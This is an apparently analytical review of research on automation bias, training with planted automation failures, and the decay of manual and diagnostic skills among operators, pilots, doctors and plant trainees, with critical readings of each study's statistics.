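An explanation can make people follow advice more often whether or not it is right. This may improve average performance and still leave people worse at catching errors. Suppose that the person has to accept or reject each recommendation, and that rejecting a wrong one leads to the right outcome. Let q be the share of recommendations that are right, a the share of right ones that the person accepts, and w the share of wrong ones that the person accepts. The share of correct decisions is

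q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

If the aid is right 80% of the time, and a person accepts 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice, 76% of decisions are correct. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, the share of correct decisions rises to 82%, but the person catches 50% of the aid's errors instead of 60%. An experimenter who reported only overall accuracy would call these explanations a success. This apparent benefit grows as the aid becomes more reliable.

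Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an imperfect aid in a simplified simulation of avoiding collisions at sea. In one experiment, they told participants beforehand which features of the task the aid used to make its recommendations. Participants followed the aid more often and performed better, but an improvement that comes from following an aid more often does not show that people got better at recognising its errors. In the other experiment, the aid showed a confidence estimate with each recommendation, which brought no benefit.

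Confidence estimates may fail to help because people tend to follow an aid less when it shows low confidence, so they reject more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice. The estimates are useful only if low confidence coincides with errors. They do not help when the aid is confidently wrong, which is when a person most needs to step in.

In fields such as medicine, designers add explanations to the advice of AI systems. De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025), in *Can Less Be More?*, cite work by Bansal and colleagues (2021) showing that explanations can convince people to go along with an AI system's reasoning even when it is wrong. A system that recommends one option and lists the evidence for it also gives the user little reason to consider others. Miller (2023) proposed that the system instead make no recommendation and give feedback on the options the user suggests.

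De Vries and colleagues compared two designs in a study of 11 doctors and 10 medical students, who diagnosed forearm fractures in children and chose treatments. One design gave a single recommendation with the features that supported it, and the other evaluated the user's own hypotheses. The 12 cases were real, but medical experts wrote everything the systems displayed, so no working AI model was involved. In three cases the system miscalculated how far the bone was displaced and so supported the wrong treatment.

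None of the differences between doctors and students was statistically significant. On the three wrong cases, students seemed to do worse when they tested their own hypotheses than when they received a recommendation, by 0.70 on the paper's accuracy measure, while doctors seemed to do slightly better, by 0.27. De Vries and colleagues suggest that novices lack the knowledge to use the less automated design well. But the students' difference is no larger than its standard error, and a note to the results reverses the meaning of the plus and minus signs, so even the direction is somewhat uncertain.

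The paper acknowledges that the study was underpowered. If the true effect were as large as the measured one, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in four, and a reliable test would need about 50 people per group. The experiment also had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show whether explaining wrong advice made it more convincing.

Advice can also be convincing because it is familiar. Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli had 34 air traffic controllers resolve conflicts with an AI system whose advice varied in transparency and in how closely it was personalised to the controller. Personalisation affected how well the controllers resolved conflicts and how they responded to the advice, including whether they accepted it. A controller who recognises a familiar solution may feel less need to check whether it fits the traffic.

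In the fracture study, the advice was wrong in a quarter of the cases, which is often enough to make an attentive doctor suspicious. The results are therefore weak evidence of how doctors would respond to a first unsound explanation after hundreds of sound ones.

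## Training people with automation that fails

People who have never seen an automated system fail have little reason to check it, however clearly it displays what it is doing. Trainers can warn people that the system will sometimes fail, or let it fail during training and show them what they missed. Researchers have compared the two approaches mainly with engineering students in one Berlin laboratory, using the AutoCAMS simulation of a life-support system.

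### A warning compared with two missed alarms

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 students who had never used the simulation, and excluded one from the analysis for not following the instructions. The students learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour first session. On another day they learned to work with an aid that raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended actions. The experimenters told everyone that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check it.

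About half the students got only this warning, and the aid handled all ten faults correctly during their hour of training. For the others, the aid stayed silent during two of the ten faults. These students had to record every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done. The feedback is important because people learn nothing from a failure that they overlook and nobody points out.

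All the students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Failure during the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had also met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm (fault 10) | 80% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked the fault |
| Second missed alarm (fault 13) | 22% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked the fault |
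| Wrong diagnosis (fault 14) | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

The first row is the best evidence that experiencing failures works better than hearing about them. The percentages fit 8 of 10 warned students and 2 of 11 others, which leaves 2 of the 23 students unaccounted for. With so few people, the true rates could be about 44% to 97% for the warned students and 2% to 52% for the others. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though its direction is fairly secure.

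The students who had experienced missed alarms also checked more readings while the aid indicated that all was well. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, they opened about 19 a minute, compared with 14 for the warned students. This is apparently why they noticed the silent fault more often.

By the second missed alarm, the gap had closed because the warned students had now experienced a failure too. Training with failures helped people handle their first failure but made no visible difference afterwards. It is still very valuable where the first failure could be a disaster, but where failures are frequent and do little harm, people will learn the same lesson at work.

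### People learn about the failure they met

The last row of the table shows the limit of the method. On the fourteenth fault, 17 of the 23 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, even though all of them had worked through two missed alarms earlier in the session. The two groups followed it about equally often, and they had checked the aid's earlier diagnoses equally well, opening about 60% of the relevant readings on average. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it, but their training did not explain this difference.

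In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), all 24 participants heard that the aid might fail, and some also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. According to Bahner and colleagues, who discuss a 2006 report that appears to describe the same experiment, these people later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told. But they did not look at the process more often when the aid was silent. Only five participants (about 21%) followed the wrong diagnosis in the test. If the two groups were equal in size, a difference in errors would have been statistically significant only if all five had been in the group that was merely told. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how this training affects checking, but very weak evidence about its effect on errors.

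One explanation is that people trust an aid with an alarm in two separate ways. Research on warning systems distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no precautions while it is silent. A missed alarm shows that silence is unsafe, but it gives no reason to doubt the diagnoses the aid does make. Every diagnosis in the missed-alarm training was correct, so the students drew a sensible conclusion. Bahner and colleagues think it is desirable to distinguish the functions in this way, since a person who distrusts a whole system because one part is weak loses the benefit of the rest.

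However, Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust spread from one function of a system to others, and researchers have disagreed about whether compliance and reliance are independent. The Berlin students could see clearly whether each function worked and received feedback, which may have helped them judge the functions separately.

In *Experience of Automation Failures in Training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process. Some had an automatic repair system that always worked, some had one that missed faults, and some had one that misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. This agrees with the Berlin result and suggests that partial training could be dangerous, because people who have only experienced missed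 alarms may become more confident that the alarms an aid does raise are correct.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every automated function and the ways in which it can fail. A rough calculation shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that a share s of the failures people eventually meet are of a kind they trained for, and that the rates for the first missed alarm apply to failures in general. The share of people who make an error at their first failure is then

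s × 18% + (1 − s) × 80%

If the training covers half of the failures, the result is 49%. Designers can seldom list every way a complex system might fail, so training will usually leave some kinds of failure uncovered.

It is hard to train people for the failures of general-purpose AI assistants because one assistant may search for documents, summarise them, calculate and write code, and it can go wrong differently in each task. If the effects of training are as specific here as in AutoCAMS, a user who has caught an invented reference will check references more carefully but keep trusting the calculations. This prediction extrapolates from students working with a simulated spacecraft. Researchers could test it by training one group of users on invented references and another on wrong calculations, then giving both groups an assistant that makes one mistake of each kind.

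### What one bad diagnosis does over two hours

In the missed-alarm experiment, people experienced the failures in training and were tested immediately afterwards. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) examined what happens after people experience failures and the aid then continues to work correctly. Manzey and colleagues later published the 2010 experiment again, as the second of two, so it counts only once as evidence.

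The researchers expected that each time an aid was right, people would trust it a little more and put a little less effort into checking it. Because the aid is usually right, the reduced effort usually does no harm, which encourages people to reduce it further. The researchers expected a failure to have the opposite effect, and a much larger one than a success.

The 88 engineering students first had to pass a 45-minute test of handling faults by hand. They then used the most automated AutoCAMS aid, with the usual warning that it could fail and needed checking. For half the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault. It then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. This was the first failure for the other half.

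Trust fell sharply after the early failure, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for a single wrong one. Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, and the others 92.0%. This gap did not close over the two hours, although trust was recovering. People's ratings of trust are therefore a poor guide to whether they are still checking. In this task, the students who checked more took no longer to decide.

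Trust ratings rose over the first three blocks among students who had not seen a failure, but these students did not check less. Two hours may be too short for the aid's success to make them careless.

The number of students who followed the final wrong diagnosis was as follows.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Had not seen the aid fail | Had seen one wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
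| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The researchers report the overall difference as significant (p < .03). An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value just under .05, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than reported. Early experience of failure made a difference of six students after 5 correct diagnoses and one student after 20. These numbers cannot show whether the protection against errors was fading, so the claim that it lasts rests on the checking records.

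Adding these 44 students to the 58 alert ones in the two Berlin experiments described earlier lowers the share who followed a first wrong diagnosis from about 43% to 33%. This much variation between experiments from the same laboratory is a reason to compare groups only within an experiment.

### Checking without taking it in

Training people to check more works only if checking catches the error. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed, but the other five had.

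The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Four of the five could not answer correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much lower. Another had looked at two readings and could not recall how they related to each other. Only one of the 11 followed the aid knowing that the evidence contradicted it, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, four failed to recall what they had seen.

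Manzey and colleagues call this looking but not seeing, and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at. The questionnaire doesn't quite prove this, because someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may reconstruct the reading from it and report the value that would make the diagnosis true. The three students who remembered a normal flow fit both explanations, and under either one, the students relied on the diagnosis instead of the evidence.

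Telling trainees to check the aid is therefore not enough, and neither is recording which screens they opened. A trainer could instead ask them to state what a reading should be if the aid is right, and then open it. This would force them to compare the expected and actual readings, making a mismatch harder to overlook. This exercise is a suggestion that the Berlin experiments did not test.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

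In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, their 2010 review of the experimental literature, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias, the tendency to make omission and commission errors when using imperfect aids, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also concluded that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice". Manzey also co-authored the experiments that found benefits from training with failures, so the review and those experiments may conflict less than they seem to.

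The Berlin experiments support the claim about instructions. The experimenters told every student that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it, and 80% of those who received only this warning overlooked the first missed alarm. Simple practice gives people more time with an aid that usually works, which teaches them to trust it. Neither finding counts against practice in which the aid fails and someone points out the failure.

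The word "prevented" also sets a high standard. In the 2010 experiment, early experience of a wrong diagnosis reduced commission errors from 20% to 5% but did not eliminate them. After missed-alarm training, two of 11 students still overlooked the first silent fault, and most of the group followed the wrong diagnosis. The experiments fit the review's conclusion if it means that no training removes automation bias altogether, but not if it means that training is useless. In 2012 Manzey and colleagues themselves recommended that designers of operator training consider letting people experience automation failures, and cited the 2010 review in support.

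The strongest reason for caution is that all the positive results come from students working with simulated processes, whereas the review concluded that the bias also occurs in experts. Experienced operators have seen the automation work thousands of times, so a couple of planted failures may affect them less than they affected students who had used it for a single afternoon.

### Rehearsed emergencies and unannounced ones

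Airline pilots already train for failures much more than the Berlin students did. However, their recurrent checks have to use standard scenarios so that examiners can assess everyone alike. Training for those checks often follows the same pattern, so pilots know roughly what will go wrong beforehand.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training, once in the familiar form and once unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar form, but their responses to the unexpected emergencies were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. The researchers argue that routine training gives pilots plenty of practice in carrying out a response but little in recognising when it is needed. It therefore trains the last of the four steps of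 recovery and largely skips the first three.

Air France 447 fits this account, since both co-pilots had recently practised for unreliable airspeed and did not recognise it.

Surprise, the feeling that events do not match expectations, and startle, the involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, both make recognition harder. People make sense of a situation by fitting what they see into a mental frame, which guides where they look next and how they interpret what they find. When the frame no longer fits, they have to find another, and stress and fatigue slow that search. Trainees who already know which fault is coming do not have to search for a new frame.

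In a study published in 2018, researchers in the Netherlands compared two ways of practising for malfunctions. Twenty airline pilots flew a moving simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aeroplane, a type largely unfamiliar to them. In 14 short runs, all of them practised the same malfunctions, which were an engine failure during or just after take-off and an engine or rudder failure on the approach to a runway. Ten pilots knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each exercise several times. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. Their malfunctions came in mixed order, on different sides and at different moments, in changing wind. After the first run of each pair, the experimenters told them what had failed and how to deal with it.

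The decisive test combined malfunctions in a way that neither group had practised. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had to anticipate that they would lose control if they slowed down as usual for landing with the good engine at high power. With one engine pulling much harder than the other, the aeroplane needs a speed of about 80 knots for its control surfaces to counteract the uneven pull. The pilots could avoid the problem by landing fast, or by using little power and descending more steeply.

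The pilots who had practised unpredictably understood the situation better and performed better in this test. They had been slower to identify faults during practice, so judging the training by how smoothly it went would have favoured the worse method. Mixed practice probably helps because trainees have to work out which problem they face each time, and because changing the irrelevant details makes the relevant ones stand out.

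In the same study, unpredictable practice with engines and rudders gave no significant advantage when pilots met an unrelated surprise. This came before the decisive test. After lift-off, the displayed airspeed began to fall behind the true airspeed by one knot every second, and pilots could discover the error by comparing the display with the aeroplane's pitch, climb and response to the controls. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage, but the result is what one would expect if the pilots had learned to handle uneven thrust in new circumstances without acquiring a general skill of coping with surprise. It resembles the specificity found with the AutoCAMS aid. False airspeed was also the fault that began the loss of Air France 447.

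Both studies tested the recognition and diagnosis needed to recover when automation that has been flying the aircraft fails, but neither included such a failure. The Dutch experiment tested participants right after practice, so it cannot show how long the advantage lasts.

### Teaching drivers what the car cannot do

Drivers get far less training than pilots, and most of what they learn about their car's automation comes from advertising, manuals and the first few journeys. Explaining a system's limits to them is equivalent to the warning in the Berlin experiments, and the results are similar. On the Volvo test track, explicit instructions about what the car could not do did not prevent crashes into objects that drivers were looking at.

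Information given beforehand affects how drivers react to a failure. Researchers at Ulm University measured drivers' trust repeatedly during a first drive in a simulated car that drove itself on the motorway while the driver played a game on a tablet. Trust rose as long as everything went well, fell after a malfunction, and recovered with further trouble-free driving. In the first of their two studies, with 31 participants, trust also fell after a request to take over, although the car was working as designed and had reached the limit of what it could handle. In the second study, some drivers learned in advance why a malfunction might occur and how the car would respond, and their trust did not drop when the malfunction came.

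Explaining the limits made the failure less of a shock, which should make drivers less likely to give up on a useful system after one bad experience. But the studies measured trust, and drivers whose trust did not drop may have learned less from the failure. In AutoCAMS, the students whose trust dropped early went on checking more carefully. To judge whether informed drivers are safer, researchers would have to see how they handle a later failure that the car does not announce.

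Practice at taking over has a more measurable benefit. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers responded one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, a saving of about 33 metres at 120 km/h. A practice takeover when someone first gets the car would take little effort. But it would probably help less with failures the car doesn't announce, because the driver only rehearses responding to a request. Drivers need separate training to notice, without help, a stationary vehicle that the sensors have missed. A simulator is the obvious place for this, since nobody can safely arrange such failures on a public road.

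### Distrust, fading and the return to work

Automation has to fail far more often in training than in real use, or trainees would rarely see a failure. In the missed-alarm experiment, students worked through ten faults in an hour, and the aid missed two. If a real aid missed one fault in 1,000, trainees working at that pace would need 100 hours on average to see a single miss. Training therefore exaggerates the failure rate, in this example by a factor of 200, and Bainbridge objected that this breeds distrust.

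Distrust is harmful when people reject correct advice, switch off a system that would have protected them, or spend so long checking that they neglect other work. The Berlin results are somewhat reassuring, because a single failure raised checking without slowing decisions, and trust largely recovered while the aid worked. But people there could check the readings with a mouse click. The same increase in checking would take much more time and effort where a check means walking to another part of a plant or ordering a test on a patient. Trainers can reduce the risk by telling people that failures are more frequent in training than they will be at work, and by using few of them, since one was enough to change behaviour in the 2010 experiment.

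It is much less clear how long the effect lasts. The 2010 experiment followed people for two hours. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell tested people a week after training, and the differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the test session. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months and years in real work, and that a laboratory has to compress them into a few hours. After training, an operator might easily go for years without seeing the aid fail, and so see only evidence that it can be trusted.

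Work also lacks the feedback that made the training effective. Participants in the experiments always found out when the aid had been wrong, but at work an error that causes no harm can go unnoticed, and the person concludes that the aid was right again. Employers could occasionally plant a harmless simulated failure in ordinary work and tell the person immediately afterwards whether they caught it. The evidence for doing so is indirect, and someone who has met many planted failures may mistake a real one for another exercise.

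## Practice that keeps manual and diagnostic skills usable

Training that includes failures teaches people to check the automation, but someone who catches a failure still has to find its cause and do the work by hand. They may not have used those skills for years, and the skills may have decayed despite good training. Employers and regulators try to prevent this with refresher training and rules that require people to do the work themselves from time to time.

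It is harder to predict which skills will fade in people who supervise automation than in people who have stopped working, because supervisors are still involved in the task. An airline pilot may fly hundreds of hours a year with the autopilot steering. Watching it closely might keep the pilot's skills fresh, or the skills might fade as if the pilot had stopped flying.

### Which skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. Those who had learned to scan the instruments and move the controls well could still do so, but they had become significantly worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

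Other high-risk work shows a similar pattern. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 documents, found that people lose a skill faster when it involves many separate steps done in a fixed order under time pressure. They keep factual knowledge and continuous skills, such as steering, for longer. Some researchers think continuous skills last because people process these tasks more deeply, while others think it is because people get more chances to practise them at work.

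Recovering from an automation failure depends heavily on the skills that fade fastest, which are diagnosing the fault and finding the right procedure. Both involve many separate steps that people rarely take in normal work. Bainbridge expected the judgement behind smooth manual corrections to be among the first skills to fade, but the 1971 experiment suggests that people keep it longer than the ability to work out what is happening.

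One theory is that people keep a skill but lose access to it because newer learning competes with it. If so, a short refresher could bring back a skill that took much longer to learn. How well people first learned the skill also matters. According to the 2022 review, people with higher cognitive ability learn more in training but seem to lose it at the same rate as everyone else, so they retain more.

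### Sixteen pilots without their computer

Casner and colleagues tested how years of supervising automation had affected the skills of 16 airline pilots. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, including 623 in the previous year, and spent about five hours in a full simulator of the Boeing 747-400 they flew at work. A copilot working with the experimenters carried out the pilots' orders but never pointed out a mistake or suggested a solution.

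Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly an arrival first with the autopilot and then by hand. The pilots mostly flew well by hand. On the final approach, they kept within 300 feet of every assigned altitude and rarely strayed from the path to the runway. During the arrival, they missed assigned speeds by more than 10 knots in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot, and in 11 and 7 of 48 cases in two versions of hand flying. The researchers found no statistically significant difference during the arrival, but with so few pilots they could easily have missed a moderate one.

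The pilots' hand flying was worst when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, which was when they had the most to do. They flew with and without the flight director's steering bars, and missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one condition and 2 of 32 in the other. In the paper's table, the 12 misses came without the bars, but in its text they came with them.

Next, the experimenters took away the flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aeroplane's position and automatically moves on to each new leg. The pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts.

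| Task without the computer | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to the assigned speed | 0 of 32 |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude | 5 of 32 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

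Only one pilot made no errors. The pilots still knew how to work the beacon equipment, but they made the serious errors when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart but never descended to it.

Casner and colleagues interpret this as skill decay, but they tested the pilots only once and had no comparison group that flew without automation. Forgetting is still the most likely explanation, since all 16 pilots reported considerable early training with beacons and none had practised recently. The errors would probably be rarer on a real flight, where a second pilot would catch some of them.

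About every two minutes, the experimenters also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots' thoughts were on something else 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, compared with 5% when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight, and so had lost more skill. With 16 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .1 to .8, and less conscientious pilots might both daydream more and navigate worse.

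### Three false instruments

The pilots also faced three instrument faults. The experimenters had secretly switched off the system that normally detects such faults and alerts the crew, so the pilots had to notice them unaided.

| Fault | Mentioned a problem | Compared other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
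| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeeds were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong. They did less well at the next step, although a correct altimeter and heading indicator were in view elsewhere in the cockpit. All five pilots who did not compare altimeters strayed from their altitude.

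The airspeed fault resembles the one on Air France 447. Diagnosing it correctly did not guarantee a good response. Fifteen of the 16 pilots diagnosed it, but 15 also slowed down so much that the control column shook to warn them of a stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had two or fewer warnings, and the rest had 4 to 13.

Real crews would probably do worse than these pilots at diagnosing false airspeeds. Only the first of the three faults could have surprised the pilots. The false airspeed apparently came last, after two other instruments had misled them, so they had good reason to distrust a reading.

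Seven of the 16 pilots said that they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers only a few familiar failures, which fits their earlier finding that pilots handle rehearsed emergencies much better than unexpected ones.

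### Recent practice and precise control

Other studies suggest that hand control does suffer without practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises two of them. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

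These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted a deviation only when a pilot was more than 10 knots or 300 feet off, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. A pilot could become noticeably less precise without crossing those limits. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' manual skills as rusty. Lost precision matters most where margins are small, as at high altitude.

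Neither study assigned pilots to practise more or less, so those who had flown less by hand may also have differed in age, in the routes they flew or in how much they liked flying by hand. The results make it likely that practice preserves precision, but they do not show how much practice a pilot needs.

### Doctors without their detection aid

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at several centres before and after these systems arrived. Gan and Gan report that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these unaided examinations before and 22.4% afterwards, or about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examined.

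The study is unusually relevant because it measured professionals at their normal work. But it was observational, and Gan and Gan list several other possible causes of the decline, including changes in effort and in the mix of patients. Suppose, for example, that doctors find adenomas in 35% of older patients and 15% of younger ones. If the share of older patients in unaided examinations fell from 67% to 37%, that would produce the whole drop with no loss of skill. Such a large shift would be easy to spot, but several smaller differences could together explain part of the drop.

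Changes in effort are harder to rule out. A doctor who is used to the aid may search less carefully without it, even if they still have the skill to find adenomas. The harm to the patient is the same, but practice, which restores a lost skill, might not help a doctor who is no longer trying as hard.

Gan and Gan propose a study that could separate these causes. Teams would receive an automated aid in random order, and researchers would test them without it before they received it and at intervals afterwards. Some teams would also get extra training, to see whether it prevents a decline. Researchers could then tell whether the aid caused the loss, which they could not do by only comparing performance before and after.

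The doctors in the study knew they were working without the aid, so the result measures how well they performed after returning to manual work. It doesn't show what they would do if the aid were on and missed an adenoma.

AI assistance may also stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found experimental evidence that it can affect how people learn to use a new programming library, with results that depend on how they use the assistant. Because the study concerns learning, it provides little evidence on whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge (2025) describe a similar gap in the chemical industry in *Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!*, a German report on keeping skills fresh. Older workers got to know the plant by handling it directly, which younger workers often have no chance to do. Like the co-pilots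 of Air France 447, these younger workers have little to refresh, so they need initial training instead.

### Practice, a test or exercises

Frank and Kluge (2018) compared ways of refreshing a skill in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*. They ran three experiments, each with 80 engineering students at the Ruhr University Bochum. The students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant by setting valves and heaters in 13 steps within three or four minutes. In the first experiment, the order was always the same. In the second, the last steps depended on the temperatures in the plant, and in the third, students had to manage a second sequence at the same time.

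Four groups attended a two-hour training session on starting up a plant. A week later, three of them spent about half an hour on a refresher, and the fourth had none. The first group practised the start-up four times with the manual at hand. The second read that a small town's water supply depended on the start-up, then tried it once without help. The third did computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a sequence, without running the plant. In the third week, all four groups started the plant without help. The table shows how many of the possible mistakes they made at their first attempt that week.

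| Refresher | Fixed order | Order depends on temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four practice runs with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One test without help | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Exercises without running the plant | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Students who had no refresher forgot a great deal in two or three weeks. At the end of the first session, the groups had made between 11% and 27% of the possible mistakes, but that figure comes from the best of four attempts, so the later loss looks somewhat larger than it was. In the third experiment, students without a refresher produced 44 litres of purified gas, down from 490 at the end of training. Those who had practised produced 294 litres, down from 435.

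Across the three experiments, the refreshers reduced mistakes significantly, and practice reduced them more than the single test did. The test and the exercises did not differ in effect. Frank and Kluge had considered whether testing might work best, because the effort of recalling something often strengthens memory more than further study does. This testing effect, which psychologists have shown mainly with verbal material, did not appear in these experiments.

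However, the practice group ran the plant four times and the tested group only once. The practice group may have done better because it had more runs or because the manual corrected students' errors. Giving both groups the same number of runs would show whether recalling the steps without help has any advantage.

Frank and Kluge still suggest that the test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, though they list all three refreshers as taking about 30 minutes. Their best evidence is from the second experiment, where the tested students produced an average of 160 litres of gas, compared with 106 for those who had practised. That difference was not significant, and the tested students made far more mistakes.

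Two earlier experiments by the same group, with 68 people each, had similar results. Practising or demonstrating the start-up preserved the skill, but demonstrating it was mentally harder. Rehearsing the steps in one's head or answering questions about them preserved knowledge of the procedure, but the ability to carry it out declined moderately. An employer who checks only whether staff can recite a procedure could therefore miss a decline in their ability to perform it.

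These results apply to novices over a few weeks. Most real operators have years of experience and may go months or years between uses of a skill. In the experiments covered by the 2022 review, the average gap without practice was 17 weeks, and the longest was three years. The review concluded that even a minor refresher is better than none, but it mapped the research broadly and did not pool effect sizes. Researchers from the same Bochum department wrote it, so it isn't an independent check on their experiments.

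### Whether a refresher helps with new faults

The students in Bochum practised and were tested on the same procedure, but when automation fails, people may face a fault that nobody has rehearsed. The 2022 review found only a few studies that tested whether refreshed skills carry over to new situations.

Those studies suggest that the two goals need different training. Drilling a procedure until it becomes routine helps people remember it but does not necessarily help them solve an unfamiliar problem. People who learned how the parts of a system affect one another still performed accurately after a period without practice and could apply their knowledge to new situations. This training can overwhelm beginners, so the review recommends drilling them on the basic steps first.

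In one experiment in the review, people watched a video of someone doing a complex task well and badly. Watching did not slow the loss of the skill, but people did better in a situation they hadn't met before. A refresher may therefore help people handle a new fault even when a test of the original task shows no benefit.

Crews can also lose the ability to work together. One study in the review found that team performance declined more than the loss of individual skills could explain, because coordination also got worse. Teams kept their performance best if the simulation had repeatedly disrupted their routines during training, forcing them to find new ways to coordinate. The review found no studies of refresher training for whole teams on complex tasks, although crews run most of the aircraft and power plants that this research is meant to help.

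### Trainees in a virtual plant

Vogel and colleagues tested a refresher with trainee chemical technicians at Merck KGaA. The trainees wore virtual-reality headsets to run a simulated copy of a plant that makes butyllithium. In one emergency, the temperature in a container rose and the trainee had two minutes to prevent an explosion.

Twenty-seven trainees took part in the first session in March 2023. About three weeks later, one group repeated the stage with the emergencies. About two weeks after that, in early May, 11 trainees from that group and 13 from the other took the test.

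The refreshed group resolved the emergency in 16.4 seconds on average, compared with 38.3 seconds for the other group. The p-value was .036 in a one-tailed test and would be about .07 in a two-tailed test. The other group's times varied greatly, so a few slow trainees may account for much of the gap. Both averages were well within the two minutes allowed.

The refreshed trainees also finished that whole stage in about 10 minutes instead of 16, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they had already faced the same emergency twice, and the other trainees only once. They did no better on a knowledge test or on a later stage they had not repeated. The refresher seems to have made them faster at what they had practised, but the experiment did not test them on a new fault.

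*What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025) is a journal article on the same research, and its abstract lists fewer errors among the benefits. The German report gives averages of 0.27 and 0.92 errors in the repeated stage, with a p-value of .094 for the difference in how the two groups changed. The evidence is considerably stronger for faster responses than for fewer errors.

In a second study in the article, 45 people at work played a game over three short sessions to refresh their teamwork skills. Participants liked the training, and it fit into a working day. The researchers measured how much participants used these skills and how aware they were of them, but those measures cannot show whether the teams would handle a breakdown better.

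### What regulators ask for

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines in a safety alert, SAFO 13002, that manual handling errors had increased and that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual flying skills. The FAA encouraged airlines to include hand flying in both training and normal flights. A joint government and industry working group made a similar recommendation later that year.

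It is unknown whether the advice to fly by hand worked, because nobody recorded how often pilots followed it. In 2016 the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand and had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient without it. The evidence for the advice is therefore indirect and comes mainly from the link between recent practice and precise flying.

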